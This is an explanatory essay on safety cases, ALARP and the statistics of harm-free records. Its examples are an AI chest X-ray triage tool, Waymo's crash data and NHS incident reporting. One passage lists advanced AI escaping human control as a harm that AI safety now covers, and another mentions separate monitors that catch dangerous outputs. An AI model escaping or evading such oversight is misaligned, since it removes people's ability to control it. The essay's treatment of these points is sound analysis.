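# Measuring safety as the absence of harm, and the case for publishing safety cases

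## What safety means and what a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of British nuclear plants have had to write them since 1965. The requirement later spread to chemical works, offshore oil platforms and railways, and in England the National Health Service (NHS) now expects safety cases from the makers and users of digital health products. Such arguments are needed because people mostly judge safety by the absence of harm, and prevented harm, such as an overdose that a precaution averted, leaves no trace.

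Suppose a hospital has spent five years using a digital tool that reads chest X-rays as they arrive and moves the worrying ones to the front of the radiologists' queue. Nobody has reported any harm from it.

A safe tool would produce that record, but so would an unsafe tool that had been lucky. Suppose the software swaps two patients' images whenever their names and dates of birth match and their scans arrive in the same minute. Those conditions may never have coincided at one hospital over five years. The record would also look the same if the tool had hurt people without anyone noticing. For example, suppose it ranks a man's scan as unremarkable, a tired radiologist agrees, and his cancer is diagnosed four months late. His notes describe a late diagnosis in a busy department. Nobody treating him has a reason to suspect the software, so nobody reports it and the count stays at zero.

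That last possibility deserves more weight than usual with AI. Habli (2025) argues in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that causes and effects are hard to trace because AI models are opaque and the people and systems around them are complex. His example is an unsafe medication recommendation that stems from promotional material somewhere in the model's training data. A sixth year without recorded harm would make luck a little less likely as the explanation, but it would not reveal harm that nobody traces to the system.

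### Harm, hazard, risk and safety

Harm is injury or damage to a person. In health care it includes injury from care that was wrong, late or missing, so the late cancer diagnosis counts even though the tool never touched the patient. A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm, such as two patients' images changing places. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) separates a potential source of harm from the "hazardous event" that can cause the harm, but for most purposes "hazard" can cover both. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. By these definitions, the lucky X-ray tool carries a hazard and a risk but has so far done no harm.

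Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He calls this a negative condition, because it is the absence of something, and also defines safety more affirmatively as protection from that same risk. The protection is there to produce the freedom, but only the protection can be inspected directly. A hospital can check on any working day that a second reader looks at the low-ranked scans, but it can only infer that the risk of harm is acceptable.

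This definition treats safety as the absence of unacceptable risk, not the absence of all harm. Habli traces the idea to William Lowrance's 1976 book on acceptable risk. The reasoning is that complex technologies are rarely completely safe. A surgeon's incision, for example, is a physical injury that patients accept because of what they expect to gain. So neither one injury nor five years without one is enough to show whether a tool is safe.

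People can therefore measure the likelihood and severity of harm, but they have to judge whether that much risk is acceptable. Habli goes further and calls risk a social construct rather than an objective truth, which seems stronger than the definition needs. How often the software swaps images is a fact about the software and the hospital, even if nobody knows the figure. Whether one swap in a million scans is tolerable is a judgment that data alone can't settle. Habli more usefully asks to whom the risk is acceptable, and given what else. The manager who gets faster reporting may well answer differently from the patient whose unusual anatomy causes the model to make errors. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust such as regulators, to take a real part in the decision.

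### How much risk is acceptable

British safety law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the sacrifice needed to reduce it further, in money, time or trouble, would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The test dates from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board, in which Lord Justice Asquith pictured the risk and the sacrifice on opposite sides of a pair of scales. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) explains the judgment's importance. Lord Cullen had led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster. Statutes tend to use the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, treats the two terms as interchangeable outside formal legal drafting.

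ALARP favours safety, because an organisation must adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, as HSE explains in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Suppose an extra daily check costs £120,000 a year and prevents harm worth £100,000. The check would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Under ALARP the hospital would very probably have to pay for it, since a cost only a fifth above the benefit is hard to call gross. If the check cost £10 million, the hospital could refuse. Asquith's wording sets no ratio, so deciding whether a cost is grossly disproportionate takes judgement. The risk that remains after the measures are in place is the residual risk, and Feakins and colleagues stress that a named duty holder has to decide whether to accept it or spend more.

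Asquith also insisted that the owner do this weighing before any accident. Cullen describes a 1993 case that took the same forward-looking view of risk. The court considered whether the Science Museum in London had exposed the public to risk from a cooling tower. It held that "risk" meant the possibility of danger, so it was enough to prove that the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease might escape from the tower. The prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had fallen ill. By that reasoning, a hospital asked about swapped images could not answer by pointing to five years without an incident.

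### A longer list of harms

This assumes agreement on what counts as harm, and in AI there is none. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the meaning of "safety" has broadened. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed in 2016 that harm-related words tend to broaden in meaning over time. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It now also includes aggression between adults, at work and online, and acts that were unintended or happened only once.

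They take as their baseline safety science, the engineering discipline behind most industrial safety standards, which deals with harm to human health, property and the environment. They argue that AI safety has expanded to cover new kinds of harm, such as discrimination by hiring software, the erosion of democratic institutions, and the possibility that advanced AI escapes human control altogether, as well as milder harm, such as anxiety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. They attribute much of this expansion to the technology, because a system that holds open-ended conversations with millions of people can do damage that a power station's control system could not.

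Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the change is progress. They expect it to help by pushing developers to state which harms they have in mind. As a drawback, they report that people in the field disagree about its boundaries, and they quote the technology journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also taking on discrimination and the retraining of laid-off workers. They also relay a warning that when benchmarks mix safety with other good qualities, a developer can present a general gain in capability as a gain in safety.

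The effect on counting is easy to demonstrate with six scenarios that Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, devised for a different purpose, to ask how far safety engineers should extend their remit. They are:

- a text generator whose fake news erodes trust in regulators;
- a sentencing tool with a racial bias;
- a self-driving car that misreads stop signs and crashes;
- a clinical decision aid that weakens trust in doctors' judgement;
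- a health screening tool that does at least as well as the existing service but worse for patients with dark skin;
- AI-made posts that undermine confidence in an election result.

| What counts as a safety harm | Scenarios that qualify |
|---|---|
| Physical and psychological injury, damage to property and the environment, as traditionally read | The car |
| The same, plus wider harms that end in a physical, psychological or environmental outcome | The car, the screening tool |
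| The same, plus wider harms that directly cause such outcomes | The car, the screening tool, the decision aid |
| The same, plus wider harms that contribute indirectly | Those three and the fake news; the sentencing tool and the election posts are arguable |
| All ethical, legal, social, political and economic harms | All six |

The tally ranges from one to six depending on the row, although the six systems are the same in every row. Habli and McDermid favour the fourth row. In any row, "no reported harm" means little without the list of harms people were looking for, and two hospitals with different lists cannot compare their counts of zero. The added harms are also harder to detect than the original ones. For example, a slow loss of trust in doctors has no specific time or place, as a crash does, and incident forms are unlikely to record it.

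The screening tool's overall results match or beat the old service's, so a hospital that looked only at totals would not notice that patients with dark skin were going undiagnosed. The traditional definition in the top row excludes these missed diagnoses. A definition of harm that includes missing care would count them from the start, which is a good reason for health care to use one.

### What goes into a safety case

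*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective (the claim that the safety case's author wants to establish), an argument, evidence, and a scope. For the X-ray tool, the claim might be that it does not expose patients to an unacceptable risk of late diagnosis. The scope might be adult chest X-rays at this hospital, with a radiologist reading every image within a day. Evidence could include a trial on past scans, a log of software faults and the five-year record. The argument explains why this evidence, including the results from past scans, supports the claim about this hospital's patients.

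A safety case differs from a folder of test reports because it includes an argument. Buhl and colleagues describe a starting assumption that the system is unsafe until somebody makes a convincing case otherwise. An author who wanted to rely on the five years without a recorded harm would have to explain how staff would have noticed a harm and connected it with the tool. An annual report can state "no incidents" without that explanation. The claims in a safety case can also be numerical. In a sketch for a general-purpose AI system, meant only as an illustration, Buhl and colleagues set the unacceptable level at a chance of one in ten million a year, or more, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

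Feakins and colleagues add that the argument should cover the whole life of a system, from design to retirement. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe mainly because of the decisions they made throughout its development, where testing was one step among many, rather than because test aircraft have not crashed. Feakins and colleagues criticise much recent writing on safety cases for AI because it bases the claim that a system is safe on a developer having looked for dangerous behaviour before release and found none. This is the same problem as in the hospital example. They also warn of "paper safety", where somebody writes a safety case to rubber-stamp a decision already made.

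### Rules and arguments

The older way to regulate danger was to write a rule. Hartley Colliery, a coal mine in Northumberland, had a single shaft, which also supplied its air. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine snapped and blocked the shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later Parliament required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. Cullen contrasts this with what followed the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works, where a badly designed modification failed and 28 people died. Flixborough had no single explanation comparable to the lack of a second shaft at Hartley. Cullen's lesson is that major accidents often come from several factors coinciding, and that the next one is unlikely to repeat the last.

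New regulations in 1984, prompted partly by the release of toxic chemicals at Seveso in Italy in 1976, required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to identify their major hazards and demonstrate that they had them under control. The nuclear industry already worked this way. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a personal account by an offshore safety official, traces the practice to the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 and the licence conditions under it. The offshore oil industry followed after 167 men died on Piper Alpha in 1988. The regulator's powers differed between these schemes. HSE did not formally approve the chemical works' documents, though it could keep demanding improvements. Under the offshore regulations of 1992, work could not lawfully go ahead until HSE had accepted the safety case, and an operator who then departed from the procedures in it could be prosecuted.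 Railways came under similar provisions in 1994. Wilkinson writes that under all the British schemes, operators must mainly demonstrate that they have found the relevant risks and reduced them to ALARP.

Cullen grants that detailed rules have merits: when the wording is specific, people know what to do, and breaches are easier to detect and prosecute. Wilkinson gives the example of the 1965 regulations on power presses, under which nobody could use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had tested every safety device. Many people credited those rules, together with active inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubts that anyone did the research to isolate the cause. But Cullen also finds that detailed rules become rigid, go out of date, and grow too complex while still failing to cover every contingency. They can also make the person running the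 plant feel less responsible, because that person may come to think that compliance is the whole job.

Safety cases can be harder for outsiders to check than rules. Buhl and colleagues point out that rules are usually public, clear-cut and of manageable length, so third parties can check them, whereas safety cases may be long, technical and not fully public. For example, anyone can find out whether a mine has the two shafts a rule requires, but a patient may have no way to see why a hospital trusts its X-ray tool.

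Publishing safety cases is meant to give the public something definite to inspect and dispute. A published safety case is one that anyone can read, in full or with stated parts removed. A patient who is told only that a tool has caused no harm in five years can believe it or not. With the safety case, the patient, or a radiologist at another hospital, could object that the scope covers adults while the hospital also scans teenagers, that the trial used images from a different make of scanner, or that nobody listed swapped images as a hazard. The proposal also fits Habli's account of acceptability, because people who bear a risk need to see the argument for accepting it if they are to have a say in whether it is acceptable.

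## Statistical theory: how much safety a harm-free record can show

A harm-free record can only put a probable upper limit on a tool's risk. That limit depends on how many times people used the tool, not how many years passed. A hospital that wants to rely on five harm-free years has to say what that limit is.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that one use of the tool causes a serious harm, and assume that each use is independent of the others, like tosses of a coin. The chance of one harm-free use is 1 − p, and the chance of n harm-free uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left standing solves

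(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If no event occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

By the same formula, to rule out a serious harm rate above 1 in 10,000, a hospital needs about 30,000 harm-free uses (3 ÷ 0.0001). Ten thousand would be too few, because a tool that harms one patient in 10,000 still has a 37% chance of harming no one in that many uses.

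Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule of three when somebody reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon with 100 operations and no disasters can claim only that the disaster rate is probably below 3%. Eypasch and colleagues credit the rule to the statistician Hanley and restrict it to samples above 30, because the approximation is poor for small ones.

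*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates two judgments a safety case should deliver: how safe the system is, and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. Under the rule of three, higher confidence means a weaker safety claim. The same 30,000 harm-free uses support a limit of 1 harm in 10,000 uses at 95% confidence, or about 1.5 in 10,000 at 99%.

### Harm that nobody notices

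The derivation assumes that staff would have noticed every harm and connected it with the tool. Suppose they notice only a share s of harms. The chance that one use produces a recorded harm is then ps rather than p, and the number of uses needed becomes

n ≈ 3/(ps)

If staff notice one harm in ten, the hospital needs 300,000 uses without a recorded harm, instead of 30,000, to support the same claim. Health services miss much of the harm they cause, so a low s is a realistic assumption.

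If the hospital runs 50,000 scans a year through the X-ray tool, it runs 250,000 over the five years. With perfect detection, the clean record would put the harm rate below about 1 in 80,000. If staff notice only one harm in a hundred, the limit rises to 1.2 in 1,000, so up to 300 patients could have been harmed without staff recording any harm. Running more scans lowers the limit on the rate but not the limit on the number of unnoticed harms, which stays at 3/s, where s is the share of harms that staff notice.

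So the record supports no particular limit unless the hospital has a separate estimate of s, for example from specialists who reread a random sample of low-ranked scans.

### Comparing two tools

Often the real question is whether a new tool is safer than the old one, and this takes far more data. Let p₁ be the harm rate with the old tool and p₂ the rate with the new one. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, the number of uses needed in each group is approximately

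n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, the formula gives roughly 470,000 uses in each group. The study would need nearly a million patients, and its result would depend on about 47 harms in one group and 24 in the other. Halving the rate of a rare harm is a large clinical improvement, but few hospitals could demonstrate it from their own records.

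Poor detection makes this worse too. If staff notice one harm in ten with either tool, each group needs about 4.7 million uses. If they watch the new tool more closely and notice twice the share of its harms, the counts will not show a real halving of harm.

Comparing one procedure's upper limit with another's measured rate is misleading. Suppose an old procedure has harmed 5 patients in 1,000, and a new one has harmed none in 300. The rule of three gives the new procedure an upper limit of 1%, so it looks twice as dangerous as the old one, whose measured rate is 0.5%, even though the new one has harmed nobody. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in this way, and also against combining several upper limits, because doing so compounds their pessimism. For example, if a hospital tracks five hazards over the same 30,000 uses and none of them causes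 harm, each has an upper limit of 1 in 10,000. Adding the five limits gives 5 in 10,000, but the limit for all five hazards together is still 1 in 10,000, because there was no harm of any of the five kinds in those 30,000 uses.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some industries require rates lower than 1 in 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a typical requirement for critical aircraft systems of less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion failure-free hours. Running continuously, one machine would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand machines would need more than 300 years.

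In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing could not establish such rates. They also examined the ways engineers hoped to get round the problem. One was to fit a "reliability growth" model, which extrapolates from the pace at which testers find and fix faults, but they showed that these models also need excessive testing.

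Another approach was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions check each other. If their failures are independent, two programs that each fail once in 30,000 hours would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But different programmers can make mistakes on the same difficult case, and confirming independence at such low rates would take as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid. Three decades later, Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse versions increase reliability, but they find it very difficult to say by how much.

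Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. In Bayesian statistics an assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what they believe about the failure rate, and updates it as evidence comes in. Suppose the assessor knows next to nothing and treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t hours without failure, the chance of surviving x more hours works out as

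t/(t + x)

When x equals t, the probability is one half, so n failure-free hours give only about an even chance of n more. To be 99% sure of getting through the next thousand hours without a failure, this assessor would need to have seen 99,000 failure-free hours. Even that record would be far too short to support a target of a billion hours.

The even chance depends on which prior the assessor uses to express ignorance. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on low rates and raises the figure to about 71%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that supposedly noninformative priors can give conflicting advice. But neither figure is close to the assurance that an aircraft needs.

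None of this proves that such software is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has come from software that failed to meet its specification. They trace the failures to the requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. The software's record of meeting its specifications came from slow, expensive engineering by people who understood how it worked.

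The results also do not rule out measuring less extreme failure rates. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He thinks this is worth doing because it helps show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. In his view, a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk that a measured failure rate would have revealed.

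### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied similar arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. The American traffic death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

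Showing with 80% power that the cars' death rate was 20% lower than human drivers' would take 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars. Reported injuries are far more common than deaths, so showing the same improvement for them would take about 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling rides to the public.

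A decade later, Waymo's driving record can be compared with those figures. The robotaxi company, owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to June 2026, in five American urban areas. It estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

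The any-injury result is based on many events, roughly 180 crashes against an expected 1,020. The serious-injury result is based on only about 3, against an expected 58. That count alone is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%, though even the low end would be a large improvement.

Three of the five areas had no serious-injury crashes, so the rule of three applies directly. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for each.

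| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Human serious-crash rate per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's upper limit per million miles (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10.1 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 0.35 |

The Los Angeles record is convincing. The Austin record is borderline, because Waymo uses two-sided confidence intervals, which replace the 3 with about 3.7 and raise the upper limit to the human rate. In Atlanta, a fleet that drove exactly as well as local people would have had about a one-in-seven chance of no serious crash. The "100%" figure for Atlanta is compatible with a rate more than 1.5 times the human rate.

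Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Waymo's 271 million miles are only now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, and that figure assumed no deaths of any kind. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, it would need more than 50 years to reach the 11 billion miles required to detect a 20% reduction in deaths, though it would need far fewer miles if the true reduction were much larger.

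The uncertainty in comparing Waymo's accident record with that of human drivers comes from the number of events in the smaller group and the size of the difference. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) suggests that direct comparison is limited because Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year, but this hardly matters statistically. Waymo illustrates why with exam results. In a school district where 30% of pupils fail, a class of 20 with ten failures is not statistically distinguishable from the rest, but a class of 20 with one failure is. Comparing the class with a whole state instead of the district barely changes either result.

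How human crashes are counted matters more. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, whereas robotaxi companies must report every one. The detection problem therefore applies here too, with a different s for each group. Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the estimated reduction would be smaller, at roughly 74%, but the conclusion would still hold. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything makes its cars look worse in the comparison.

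Infobae also relays the criticism that the average human driver is too easy a benchmark, because that average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are now. That is a fair reply for a city deciding whether to admit the cars, but it would not satisfy someone choosing between a robotaxi and a new car with an attentive driver.

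Independent researchers broadly agree with Waymo on injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Clubic reports that the study found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers and 68% fewer crashes overall, although in Austin the overall crash rate was 4% higher. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* adds that companies must report crashes but need not report miles. Waymo volunteers its mileage but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates, or even set an upper limit on the rate for a company that reports no crashes.

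### Where the assumptions break

All of this arithmetic treats uses as independent, in a stable setting, with an unchanged product. Real deployments regularly violate all three conditions.

Faults tend to cluster. Suppose ten hospitals each run 3,000 scans through the X-ray tool without harm. If the dangerous fault occurs at random across the 30,000 scans, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 scans. But if the fault occurs only at hospitals whose scanners use a certain image format, and quickly causes harm there, the scans amount to ten independent trials, one per hospital. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 then gives an upper limit of 26%, so the record is consistent with about one hospital in four having the fault.

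A safety record from one setting may also not apply to another. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets and excludes freeways. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that in November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because they kept driving into active construction zones. The 271 million miles on city streets had little bearing on that hazard. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), Waymo told regulators of eleven closed-lane incidents on freeways between 1 October and 9 November and said that none caused a collision or an injury. The injury count for these incidents would have been zero, but the regulator called the freeway driving an imminent hazard. Waymo also notes that the cities in its analysis get no significant snow, and it has been preparing to launch in Denver, where it snows in winter.

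A product update may also make earlier uses irrelevant to the safety record. Suppose the X-ray tool has 30,000 clean uses, the maker updates the software, and 1,000 clean uses follow. The limit is 3 in 1,000 if we count only the new version, and just under 1 in 10,000 if we count both, a difference of a factor of 31. Which limit is right depends on whether the update could have changed any behaviour that matters for safety. That has to be determined from the software, because the usage data cannot show it.

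Under the strict reading, which judges each version only on its own record, frequent updates severely limit how much safety a harm-free record can show. A hospital that runs 50,000 scans a year and receives a new version every month uses each version about 4,200 times. The upper limit on the rate of harm therefore never falls below about 7 in 10,000, however many years the hospital goes without harm. Pooling the records of all versions avoids this problem, but it assumes that no update introduced a new fault, and even an update meant to fix a fault can introduce another.

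A company could also use software updates to make its safety record look better. In May 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a police officer directing traffic, lost sight of the officer, and rolled forward into a collision. AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out a software fix in mid-September. A company could argue that such a crash no longer counts because it happened on the old software, but then the crash-free miles on that software should not count either. Waymo's safety figures are consistent because they pool both miles and crashes across versions, but they describe an average of past software rather than the version now on the road.

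### Combining earlier evidence with the record

Developers usually start with some evidence about safety, such as design reviews, trials on past scans, and experience with earlier versions. Littlewood, Strigini, Bloomfield and others at City, University of London, developed conservative Bayesian inference, which lets an assessor count this evidence without describing their beliefs in full.

The assessor commits to one statement: before the tool goes into use, there is a probability θ that its harm rate is no higher than some strict engineering target, ε. The claim they eventually want to support is weaker, that the rate is no higher than b. Many different priors fit the assessor's one statement, and the method uses whichever is least favourable to the claim. That prior puts all of the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After n harm-free uses, the confidence that the rate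 is no higher than b is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose the strict target ε is 1 in 100,000 and the weaker claim b is 1 in 10,000. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the tool meets the strict target needs about 8,300 harm-free uses to reach 95% confidence in the weaker claim, instead of the 30,000 required by the rule of three. One who is 80% sure needs about 17,300. One who is only 50% sure needs about 32,700, slightly more than under the rule of three, so earlier evidence this weak does not reduce the number of uses needed.

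This approach also helps with updates. The assessor can use the old version's record, along with an analysis of what changed, to justify a value of θ for the new version, rather than discarding that record or pooling all of it with the new version's.

Somebody has to defend θ, and the answer is sensitive to it. The assessor also needs some confidence that the system meets a target stricter than the claim. If ε and b are the same, the worst-case prior puts the remaining probability just above the target, where the record can hardly distinguish it from the target itself, and the guaranteed confidence stays at θ however long the clean record grows. A single harm also reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero unless the assessor has committed to some minimum harm rate above zero. Without that minimum, one prior that fits the assessor's statement puts all of θ on a harm rate of exactly zero, which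 a single harm rules out.

A high θ is particularly hard to justify for machine-learning systems. In conventional critical software, most of that early confidence comes from understanding how the program works. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers currently lack this understanding of learned models and have to rely on black-box methods that "deliver very low confidence", such as random testing and red-teaming, where testers try to provoke failures. They recommend adding components that engineers can understand, such as a simple, separately checked monitor that catches dangerous outputs. The maker of the X-ray tool could probably defend a high θ more easily for a short program that checks the patient number on every image than for the model that ranks the scans.

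*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to any deliberate conservatism, because a cautious upper limit can distort later decisions that rely on it. It recommends being "candid", which means putting all the available information into the prior and using the full range of uncertainty that results. This is good advice for a hospital choosing between two tools, where exaggerating the risk of one may steer patients towards the more dangerous one. A regulator reading a manufacturer's safety case has more reason to prefer the cautious limit, because the manufacturer would supply the candid prior.

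## Records of harm in health care: what gets counted and what is missed

Researchers can estimate the share of harms that staff notice and record by counting the harms to one group of patients in two ways and comparing the lists. They usually find that this share is very low, so a hospital's incident count depends at least as much on how readily its staff report harms as on how safe its care is.

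WHO's *Patient safety* (2023) estimates that health care harms around one patient in ten, and that about half of this harm is preventable. The NHS investigates very little of it. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), people in England have around 600 million interactions with the NHS each year, and about 3,000 of them, or 1 in 200,000, lead to a safety investigation. The two figures are compatible because many interactions are brief and low-risk, and because trusts can investigate only as many incidents as their staffing allows. The number of investigations is therefore almost no guide to the number of harms.

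### Incident reports

A harm enters a hospital's incident count only if a member of staff notices that something went wrong, thinks it worth reporting and finds time to fill in a form. Harm from software is probably missed mostly at the first step, because a wrong output often looks like an ordinary clinical misjudgement.

In *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007) measured how much a large English hospital's reporting system missed. Reviewers read the case notes of 1,006 admissions, and the researchers then checked what staff had reported about the same patients. The two methods together found 324 incidents, of which staff had reported 54. The reporting system did worse on incidents that harmed patients: reviewers found harm in 110 admissions, and staff had filed reports for only 6 of those (about 5%).

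The reviewers also missed incidents, finding 33 of the 54 (61%) that staff had reported. If they also found 61% of the unreported ones, the true total was about 496, and about 170 appeared in neither the reviewers' findings nor the staff reports. This estimate assumes that reported incidents were no easier to spot in the notes than unreported ones. Serious incidents are probably more likely to be both reported by staff and found by reviewers, which would make the true total higher.

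American hospitals showed a similar gap. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' reporting systems had recorded only about 14% of the harms that doctors identified from Medicare patients' records. Staff had often seen the event but had not thought it needed reporting.

When staff report only a small share of harms, better reporting can easily hide a real change in safety. Suppose a hospital harms 1,000 patients in one year and staff report 5% of the cases, or 50. The next year it harms 800, but staff report 10%, or 80, after a campaign to encourage reporting. Reports have risen by 60% even though harm has fallen by a fifth. A manager who blamed staff for the rise could probably reduce the number of reports the following year without making patients any safer.

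### Reading patients' records

In record review, trained reviewers read the notes of a sample of patients and judge whether care caused an injury and whether staff could have avoided it. The method can therefore find harm even when nobody filed a report. Much of our knowledge of the scale of harm comes from record reviews such as the Harvard Medical Practice Study of 1991. The 1999 report *To Err Is Human* launched the modern patient safety field, but little of its material was new, according to *Measurement of Patient Safety* (2019), a primer from AHRQ, the American agency for health care quality.

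Reading whole records is slow, so many hospitals use trigger tools. A trigger is a clue in the record that often accompanies harm, such as a dose of naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, or an unplanned return to the operating theatre. Reviewers look for triggers first and investigate only where they find one. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023) applied a trigger method to a random sample of admissions from 2018 at 11 Massachusetts hospitals and found at least one adverse event, meaning an injury from care, in nearly a quarter of the admissions.

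In *"Global Trigger Tool" Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared three methods of detecting adverse events in the same 795 patients at three American hospitals. One method used automated indicators to search discharge codes for likely complications.

| Study | Patients | Method | Share of known events it caught |
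|---|---|---|---|
| Sari and colleagues | 1,006 admissions | Case-note review | 303 of 324 (94%) |
| | | Staff reports | 54 of 324 (17%) |
| Classen and colleagues | 795 patients | Trigger tool | 354 of 393 (90%) |
| | | Automated indicators | 35 of 393 (9%) |
| | | Staff reports | 4 of 393 (1%) |

These percentages overstate the share of events each method finds, because the totals include only events that at least one method found. The 17% and the 1% also measure different things, because Sari and colleagues included incidents that hurt nobody.

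Reviewers can find only what the notes contain, so they would not connect the late cancer diagnosis in the earlier example with the X-ray tool. A hospital could write a trigger for such cases. Each month it could list every patient diagnosed with lung cancer within a year of an X-ray that the tool had ranked as unremarkable, and ask a radiologist to reread the X-ray. Standard trigger tools predate such software and do not include this check.

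Reviewers also disagree about which harm was preventable, and what counts as preventable changes as medicine advances. *Preventable harm*, a BMJ article, observes that harm that seems inevitable today could be preventable in five years. A hospital's count of preventable harm could therefore rise because doctors had learned how to prevent more kinds of harm.

### Death rates

Hospital mortality ratios are appealing because deaths are hard to overlook. Analysts estimate how many of a hospital's patients would have died if its death rates had matched the national pattern for patients of the same age, diagnosis and other recorded characteristics. They divide the actual deaths by this expected number and, in the version that English hospitals have used longest, multiply by 100. A ratio of 110 then means 10% more deaths than expected.

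Several things besides safety affect a hospital's ratio of actual to expected deaths. If a nearby hospice opens, some patients will die there instead of in the hospital, which lowers the ratio. If coders start recording patients' other illnesses more thoroughly, the same patients look sicker in the records, so the expected number of deaths rises and the ratio falls.

Hospital death rates are difficult to use as a measure of safety because most people who die in hospital would have died however good their care was. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), reviewers read the records of 3,400 deaths at 34 English trusts and judged 3.6% of them avoidable. The trusts with more avoidable deaths did not have significantly higher hospital-wide mortality ratios.

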